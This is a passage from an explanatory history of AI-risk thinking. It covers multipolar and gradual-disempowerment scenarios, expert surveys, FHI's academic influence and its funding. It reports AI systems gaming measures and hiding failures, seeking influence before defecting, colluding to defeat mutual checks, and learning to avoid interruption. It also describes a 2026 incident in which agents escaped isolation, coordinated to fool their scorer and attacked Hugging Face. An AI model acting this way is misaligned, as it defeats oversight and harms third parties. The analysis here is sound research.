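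Limits on capability have also lasted. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is a form of motivation selection, while containment restricts what a system can reach and monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour so that people can intervene. Carlsmith expects control over an AI's options to be most useful with systems that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks developers will probably need a mature science of motivation by the time they build a superintelligent system.

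## Accounts of the danger without a single dominant agent

The control problem concerns one machine and the people who build it. But a world with many capable AI systems could go badly even if none of them became strong enough to take over, and even if each did roughly what its owner asked. Several writers have worked out how this might happen, and most of them accept more of Bostrom's account than they reject.

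### People as horses

In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself considers multipolar outcomes, in which several powers or AI systems continue to compete after the takeoff. He asks readers to imagine machine workers that are cheaper and more skilful than people in almost every job, and compares people in this position to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors replaced them. A few human jobs might survive because customers care who did the work, much as some buyers now pay extra for goods handmade by indigenous craftspeople.

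Suppose a program can do an accountant's job for $2,000 a year in electricity and hardware. An employer who cares only about cost will not pay a human accountant more than that, which is too little to live on in a rich country. If the same happens in nearly every occupation, people who depend on wages will need charity or state support. People who own land or shares could become very rich because the economy would be growing quickly, but only while the law protected their property.

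Bostrom worried more about the long run. Competition would favour artificial workers that copied themselves freely and wasted nothing on leisure, and he imagined an immensely productive society with no conscious beings left to enjoy it. This outcome requires neither a treacherous turn nor conquest by an AI. Bostrom still assumes in this chapter that machines reach superintelligence, and the chapter gets much less attention than the book's scenario of a single winner.

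### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, challenged the book more directly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Bostrom's own institute. He questioned whether a superintelligence had to be an agent, and proposed that superintelligent ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. One of these services would develop new ones.

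He accepted that AI might improve AI very quickly. Advances in AI can eventually automate any human task, including those that remain in AI research, so AI can speed up that research. But this doesn't require any machine to rewrite itself. One system might search for better training methods while another tests the results, and people decide which products to build from them.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superintelligent translator might draw on more knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry than any person has, but its task ends when it delivers the text. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it has no reason to put effort into anything else. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the instrumental convergence thesis, arguing that even a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal, which gives it little reason to seek survival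 or resources.

Drexler warned that a world of services could still be unsafe, because the services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors more power, and produce addictive products. He also thought researchers needed to study how to stop a group of services from starting to behave like an agent.

His forecast held up well at first. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, credits him with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. AI research has also followed his model so far. AI systems write most of the code at leading companies, but staff use them to build the next systems, and they do not redesign themselves.

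Language models fit Drexler's account less well, because he expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems, but a single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. A company can turn such a model into a general agent by giving it tools and a long assignment. Drexler argued that highly general agents would offer no compelling value over services, yet by 2026 AI companies were competing to sell agents that worked for hours with little supervision. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists when people might still want agents among the questions his recent work leaves underexplored.

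His model includes agents with limited tasks, so the popularity of agents does not refute it. An agent that spends six hours repairing a program and then stops is still providing a service. The model fails if agents regularly go beyond their assignments, or if customers want systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano kept Bostrom's worry about AI's goals but doubted that one AI would surprise its makers and overpower everyone. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two connected stories about a world that uses AI almost everywhere.

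The first starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city wants its AI-run police to make people safer. It cannot measure safety directly, so it rewards the system for reducing complaints and making residents feel secure. At first the system does this by preventing crime. Later it earns more reward by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Officials notice and improve the measure, but the system gets around the new one too. Eventually the measures become so complicated that only other AI systems can repair them, and the city has to judge those systems by simple measures as well.

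If the same thing happens in companies, legislatures and the media, people gradually lose the ability to steer society. AI advisers might manipulate investors into believing that they are changing the world. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Since people really would be getting richer for a while, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano admits that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or other familiar institutional failures.

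His second story is closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Training tests many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well if good scores bring influence. Such systems make themselves useful, and companies, police forces and armies come to depend on them. People fix the small failures, which may leave them without a clear warning of a large one. Then a war or serious cyberattack disrupts a few systems, and their failure exposes others to conditions they have never encountered. If society can no longer recover from many systems failing at once, the influence-seekers have nothing more to gain from cooperating.

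This account keeps the instrumental convergence thesis but does not assume a single scheming agent. Whether it could happen depends on how often training produces systems that seek influence, and Christiano says he does not know. It could be often, because many goals would lead a system to seek influence and few match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are clever enough to fake it.

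His disagreement with Bostrom is partly about the speed of takeoff. He concedes that if takeoff is fast enough, AI will not have time to spread through the economy, and the same problems will play out inside one laboratory.

### Damage that accumulates

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, named the two kinds of account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes an existential catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse.

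She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens no longer trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids blacks out large parts of three continents. Financial markets, already destabilised by AI trading, crash, and riots follow. False stories make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions have changed. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

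Kasirzadeh keeps the standard definition of an existential catastrophe, but her scenario does not depend on a superintelligence or its goals, so orthogonality and instrumental convergence play no part in it. She would keep international control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks and add a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Her account makes fraud, surveillance and unemployment part of the study of existential risk, though many researchers had treated them as a separate subject.

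Her argument is least convincing on whether the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world economy recovered from it. An irreversible collapse would require something else, such as a war so destructive that the survivors could never rebuild.

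### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the economy might never crash. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far.

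Their account of the state shows how this dependence could end.

1. Companies that let AI do the work and make the decisions outcompete companies that keep people in charge.
2. Wages shrink, and the government collects less tax from workers and more from the profits of AI.
3. The government has less need for an educated and productive population, so it loses a reason to invest in people or grant them rights.
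4. It automates the police and the army, whose human members could once have refused orders.
5. Elections continue, but voters have little left to bargain with, and politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the law.

No AI has to seize power in this sequence, and each one could follow its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They agree with Bostrom that a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, but they do not think it would require a sudden jump in ability, a coordinated betrayal or a decisive strategic advantage.

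Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway complicates this evidence because it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. It had firm democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country might protect itself by acting early. But Norway still needs people to work and pay taxes, so it cannot show what would happen if a state needed neither.

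An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats meeting people's economic needs as a large part of managing this risk, along with controlling how AI enters society. The two positions are compatible if people secure their political rights before they lose their economic power.

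People could also lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose that activity serving people makes up 95 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while activity serving only AI systems makes up 5 per cent and grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years, the part serving people has fallen to 15 per cent of the total. After 30 years, it is 2.4 times its original size but less than 2 per cent of the total. These growth rates are invented, but they show why rising living standards would not be good evidence that people were keeping their influence. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

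Drexler disagrees with the first step of the sequence. He argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, since they can take its advice and still decide for themselves. This is plausible for a choice that a company makes once a year, but much less so for thousands of decisions a second, or for a plan so complicated that the directors can only approve it on trust. Kulveit and colleagues expect more and more decisions to be this fast or this complicated.

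One company's refusal to go along may also not help much, because another can take its place. The researcher Andrew Critch calls such patterns "robust agent-agnostic processes", according to an AI alignment reading group's summary. These processes continue regardless of which people or machines carry out each part, and he gives wars and economies as familiar examples. Such accounts are hard to test, since almost any bad trend might seem to fit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what share of major company decisions AI makes and what share of widely read or watched material it produces.

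*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, assumes AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their hold on society. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building data centres and chip factories, so progress in AI could slow before the damage became permanent. This objection is stronger against a scenario of mounting disorder than against one in which the economy thrives.

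### Twelve hundred agents

An incident in July 2026 gave unusual evidence of how separate agents might behave together. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated. Many of them found a way to communicate, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Five months earlier, Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) had asked whether sites like Moltbook, which it described as a shared scratchpad for AI agents, might let them coordinate on a large scale.

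Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At its height, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board were involved, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

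In some ways the agents acted like a single organisation. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own results to gain information for the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators checked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

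But no agent was fully in charge. The coordinator sent only about 10 per cent of assignments during its active periods, and it complained that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. The agents were all trying to pass a test, and the report's main findings include no shared plan beyond that. Activity on the message board dropped sharply within a few days, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

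The incident fits neither Bostrom's single agent nor Drexler's well-behaved services. OpenAI had given each agent a limited task, but many knowingly went beyond it. They cooperated without merging into one system or sharing a grand final goal. The investigators warn that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the exact proportions are less certain than the fact that the agents cooperated on a large scale.

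### How many could become one

Defenders of the older picture can accept that there will be many AI systems at first and still expect something like a single power to emerge. The systems might collude, for example, if they had different goals but all preferred dividing the world among themselves to leaving people in control of it. Drexler thought developers could readily prevent collusion between question-answering systems because such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt.

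How well AI systems can check one another depends largely on how different they are. Suppose five systems check the work of a sixth, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If they are copies that tend to miss the same things, or share a goal that the plan would advance, the chance that all five miss it could be 20 per cent or higher. The agents in July had a common interest, so their behaviour is little guide to how rivals with a reason to expose one another would act. It does show that developers cannot count on agents staying separate just because they intended it.

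Bostrom also thought that the powers in a multipolar world might eventually unite by treaty, forming a singleton after the takeoff. AI systems might find this easier than countries do, because two of them could build a joint successor whose goal was a compromise between their own. That compromise might not reflect human interests.

One competitor could still win later. If two equal rivals grow by 30 and 40 per cent a year, the faster one will be about twice the size of the slower one after 10 years and nine times its size after 30, when it will hold 90 per cent of their combined resources. This assumes that the slower rival never copies the faster one and that nobody breaks up the leader. Governments have broken up dominant companies before, but a government that already depended on AI might find that harder. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a takeover of the kind Bostrom described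 easier.

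## How the question entered universities

When FHI turned to AI around 2010, the dangers of superintelligence had almost no standing as an academic subject. Sandberg recalls that many of the institute's topics were once met with "sneers of derision", and AI researchers in particular doubted that AI safety involved any real science. FHI tried to change this by holding conferences, hiring technical staff and publishing where AI researchers published. It also polled researchers about what they expected and, much later, trained students.

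### Conferences and papers

Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was newly founded. The second conference, in December 2012, ran alongside AGI-12, a conference for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at about the human level. FHI then held a meeting on the impacts of such machines. These events brought people who wanted to build very general AI together with people who feared it, though both groups were then on the fringe of computer science.

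Stuart Russell's keynote at Philosophy and Theory of AI, a conference FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, mattered more to mainstream researchers. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and few people were better placed to persuade computer scientists that the subject was respectable. FHI can't be credited with persuading him, though, because an edition of the textbook published before the conference already discussed the danger. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part in the conference.

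Sandberg gives much of the credit for these conferences to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who came to FHI through an Oxford programme on future technology that began in 2011. The programme is better known for Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood.

Armstrong and Dewey, the technical researchers FHI hired in 2011 and 2012, were the start of a group that could write for computer scientists. Armstrong wrote a paper on corrigibility with Yudkowsky and two others for a workshop at a major AI conference in 2015. In 2016 he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a conference on uncertainty in AI. If people switch off a warehouse robot whenever it goes out in the rain, the robot earns less reward outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside or to avoid the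 people with the switch. Orseau and Armstrong defined what it would mean for a learning system to be unaffected by interruptions in this way. They showed that one common learning algorithm already had this property and that they could modify another to have it.

Other FHI researchers tested a scheme in which a person watches a program learn to play video games and blocks disastrous moves until a second program learns to do the blocking. Reviewers could check papers like these without having any opinion about superintelligence, so the papers were good evidence that the field contained problems a computer scientist could work on. But they did not test Bostrom's premises. Orseau and Armstrong asked how to build a machine that does not learn to avoid interruption, and left open whether a very capable machine would overpower anyone.

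The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held the best-known meeting of this period in Puerto Rico in January 2015, bringing together AI researchers and people worried about AI. An accompanying open letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. A number of FHI staff attended the meeting, and they also took part in the Future of Life Institute's second large conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017.

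### Cambridge, and training at Oxford

Cambridge set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Its founders included the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, neither of whom was from FHI. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the centre and became its first executive director. Sandberg describes it and FHI as sibling institutes. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based in Cambridge with Oxford as a partner, followed in 2016. The involvement of a second university, with its own staff and donors, made the subject look less like one philosopher's project.

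FHI was late to start training researchers. Its job openings drew plenty of applicants, but the staff often found them too focused on a narrow topic and not interested enough in connecting it with anything else. In 2018 the institute therefore opened a Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which young researchers spent two years learning and working at FHI. That year it also began paying for doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford. These students came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects, so supervisors in those departments now had students working on FHI's questions. These efforts had little time to work before the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring in 2020, and many of the junior researchers left.

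### Asking the experts

FHI also polled AI researchers, beginning with a small survey in 2011. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a larger survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and its results had already supplied the dates Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*. They wanted to know how opinion was distributed, since some people took the risks seriously and others dismissed them as science fiction.

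Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. They approached participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI and in the Oxford meetings of December 2012, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive and how good or bad it would be for humanity. On average, respondents gave a probability of about one in three that it would be bad or extremely bad.

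Katja Grace, who also wrote the reading-group posts on Bostrom's book, then started a series of much larger surveys with colleagues from FHI and elsewhere. Her research group, AI Impacts, has continued the series. The surveys go to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, in later rounds, in a leading journal. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, summarised the fourth round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers for that round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

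| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| First round of the larger series, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Second round, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| Third round, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| Fourth round, 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The top row is not directly comparable with the others. Müller and Bostrom asked only about most human professions, whereas Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to assume that nothing disrupted scientific progress. In the fourth round, they excluded replies from people they had invited by mistake, so the results come from 1,580 of the 2,052 replies.

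*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave AI at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of two nearer milestones by 2028: building a payment website from scratch, and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one version of a 2023 question, in which 1,321 people estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. A year later the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

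The doubled median makes the change look bigger than it was, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 or 10, so a few different answers can move the median from 5 to 10. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent is hard to compare between years. It was 51 per cent in 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. For 2023, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range of 37.8 to 51.4 per cent.

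### Whether the numbers deserve their authority

Critics objected that the people who answered such surveys already believed in what they were predicting. Müller and Bostrom's survey was especially open to this objection because 72 of its 170 respondents had attended the Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence, and few people go to such meetings if they think the idea is absurd. FHI had helped to assemble the audience, polled it, and printed the result in a book that many readers took as a report of what experts believe.

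The choice of sample probably had little effect on the survey's dates but a considerable effect on its estimate of danger. The 29 most-cited researchers who answered gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machines, compared with 2040 for the whole sample. They put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent across all respondents.

The later surveys invited thousands of published researchers regardless of their views, which answers the original objection, but their samples may still be skewed. AI Impacts warns that its latest sample does not represent the whole industry and probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. Sarma and colleagues add that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part.

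A survey at Harvard shows how strongly self-selection can affect answers. Before a public event on AI and existential risk, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent for published researchers. The question's wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of this difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

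The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey may have held similar views to those who did not, but with a response rate of 10 per cent, even a moderate difference would matter. If non-respondents were half as likely to put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among all the researchers invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. Still, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered the question is about 760 researchers with recent publications at leading venues, so the worry is not confined to philosophers and outsiders, whatever the other 18,000 think.

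The dates are also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median answer was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be 56 years later. Different definitions and wording may account for part of the gap, but nobody has fully explained it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and showing the wide range of individual answers. If newspapers had followed this advice, they would have reported a later and much less precise date.

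Experts disagree just as widely about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

Beliefs about AI's distant future do not seem to make short-term forecasts less accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI experts also do not always predict the fastest progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would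 succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, said 2028, and the public said 2037. But a year of good forecasts is a weak test of a belief about 2060, and nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence.

FHI's own assessment of the surveys was modest. Sandberg's main conclusion is that experts agree on little and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts, both individual and combined. He still thinks the attitudes of AI researchers are worth recording, which is the best defence of the surveys. They are decent evidence of what part of the field believes, but they don't reliably show when anything will happen. Much of their false authority came from people who quoted them as evidence of timing.

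### Mars, and the fellows of the AAAI

Some leading AI researchers thought the whole discussion was a distraction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too remote to work on usefully yet, not that it could never happen.

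Russell later likened AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they got there. His comparison fits better than Ng's once companies say openly that human-level AI is their goal, as DeepMind and OpenAI did. Ng's remark still raises a fair question about timing, since safety work done too early may suit machines that nobody ends up building. Much of the early theory about agents with explicit final goals, for example, does not fit language models well.

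In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, challenged the surveys in an *MIT Technology Review* article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He criticised Müller and Bostrom's sample and polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

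Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who soon afterwards joined FHI to start its governance programme, replied with Russell in the same magazine two months later. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 40 years can worry about it now without contradiction. They also noted that many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

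Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show. By Etzioni's own figures, three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, so his title overstated his results. But his sample was better than FHI's first one, and his results were a useful correction for anyone who had read *Superintelligence* as a prediction for the next decade.

AI researchers are still divided, though over different questions than before. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that self-improvement was possible but not on when it might happen or what to do about it, and the academics were more sceptical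 of explosive growth than the company staff. Company staff can see unpublished results, but they also have a stake in believing that their work will change the world, and interviews with 25 people can't show which has more influence on their views.

### Two literatures

AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased hiring software and unaccountable police algorithms, developed over the same years with different people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate it is from AI safety. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for words typical of either field, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers, about 6 per cent of the total. Judged by their vocabulary, 2,874 of these papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics,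 and only 609 mixed the two.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 worked only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics. If these authors had chosen one another at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group, so the separation is real. The connections between the fields are also fragile, since 5 per cent of papers provide more than 85 per cent of them. Yet the remaining 2,328 authors had used the vocabulary of both fields, which makes the split look less sharp than Roytburg and Miller suggest.

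Roytburg and Miller describe an argument that helps keep AI ethics and AI safety apart. Many people in AI ethics think that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some in AI safety complain that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a system. The first complaint is partly about FHI's legacy, because Roytburg and Miller trace the safety field back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

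*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) instead presents AI safety as a continuation of the long tradition of safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on blurred photographs. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that treating AI safety as a synonym for existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety but not about superintelligence.

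Their method favours this conclusion. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics. They also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The search ended in November 2023, so it missed most of what researchers wrote after ChatGPT. Some problems that Bostrom's readers care about, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences, fall under other headings in the review. The share of safety research connected in some way with existential risk must therefore be higher than the smallest category suggests. Still, most peer-reviewed work on making AI safe, at least up to 2023, clearly did not need FHI's arguments.

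### How much was FHI's doing

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown faster and faster since 2016, and they assume that the spread of deep learning explains part of this. The date does not help separate the causes, because 2016 came two years after Bostrom's book, one year after the Puerto Rico conference, and four years after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

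*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, shows how the two causes worked together. It set out five research problems, including how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward and how to supervise it when human attention is scarce. Roytburg and Miller treat it as the paper that turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. But Amodei and colleagues argued that nobody had to invoke superintelligence to study these problems, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Many computer scientists could accept working on questions close to Bostrom's if they didn't have to rely on his scenario. The work was also far more attractive because machine learning had just produced systems worth making safe.

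The surveys provide another rough test of FHI's influence. Between 2016 and 2022, when FHI was at its largest and most active, the median date for machines that could do every task moved by two years, from 2061 to 2059. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved by twelve years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and FHI did nothing comparable that year. This is strong evidence that new systems changed researchers' expectations much more than arguments did. It is weaker evidence about what they chose to study, which FHI was mainly trying to influence.

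Bengio had discussed the possibility of superintelligence for years before he made its dangers his main subject in 2023, and Hinton left Google in May of that year to speak about them. Both cited the abilities of recent language models as a reason. By then they could draw on a detailed argument, a technical vocabulary and a group of younger researchers who had spent years on the problem, all of which FHI had helped to produce. Without FHI, the alarm of 2023 would probably still have come, but with less research behind it.

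### Testing the premises or taking them on trust

Newcomers to a field normally accept its starting assumptions and work on its existing problems. This was risky in AI safety, because the assumptions were the most doubtful part. Technical papers on subjects like interruptible robots seldom provided the scrutiny that Garfinkel found missing in 2020. The most thorough early challenges came from people close to the institute, such as Hanson, Drexler and Garfinkel himself. FHI deserves credit for tolerating dissent, but the source of these challenges also suggests that many outsiders had either ignored the argument or taken it on trust.

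Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a second kind of deference, in which politicians and the public rely on AI experts to tell them where the technology is heading. They argue that forecasts of a transformed society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether progress in one technology will continue for decades or level off, as it usually has. Computer scientists have no special training in such questions. Bostrom made a related point in 2009, writing that neither continued progress nor the feasibility of superintelligence could be guaranteed. Fisher and Severini nevertheless suspect that a belief in inevitable progress shaped *Superintelligence*, which they credit with a huge influence on elite opinion.

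Their criticism applies to sceptics too. Ng was confident that the problem was remote, and some fellows told Etzioni that superintelligence would never come. These were also views about the pace of history. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

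## How the question reached donors and company founders

FHI was short of money in its early years, but in 2018 it received a grant so large that much of it remained unspent. By then several famous businessmen had praised *Superintelligence*, and some of them had put money into AI safety. But a few had worried about AI before they could have read the book, so their praise is weak evidence that it changed their minds.

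### Where FHI's money came from

Sandberg writes in the institute's final report that its two largest recent grants came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford's Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
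| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | A small number of private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | $1.8 million |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by relying on the same few catastrophe models. FHI helped produce a scoring system for this risk, though Sandberg admits the subject was not a natural fit. One defender of the institute complained online that it had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work because it lacked unrestricted money, and feared that private donors would then hold that work against it.

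Sandberg writes that funding increased substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. The timing is consistent with the book having caused the increase, but there may have been other causes. The Martin School had at least doubled its yearly support by 2012, two years before the book came out. The European grant paid for research on making decisions under deep uncertainty, a broader subject than AI. The very large grant arrived four years after the book, when machine learning had become much more impressive.

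By a rough conversion, Open Philanthropy supplied more than four-fifths of the money in the last four rows. Its 2018 grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Sandberg says money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later froze hiring.

### Endorsements and Musk's gift

Elon Musk tweeted in August 2014, a month after *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain, that the book was worth reading and that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bill Gates recommended it in a public interview the following month. Fisher and Severini also count the investor Peter Thiel among its endorsers.

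Gifts of money are better evidence of commitment than book recommendations. In January 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. In the programme's first round, the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects chosen by a panel of experts. FHI's researchers received roughly a quarter of the money, and most of the rest went to people with no connection to FHI. For many academics, this was the first grant available for work on AI safety.

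Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought the company in January 2014, and later said he did so largely to keep an eye on AI. The book may have given him better arguments or made him more willing to pay for research.

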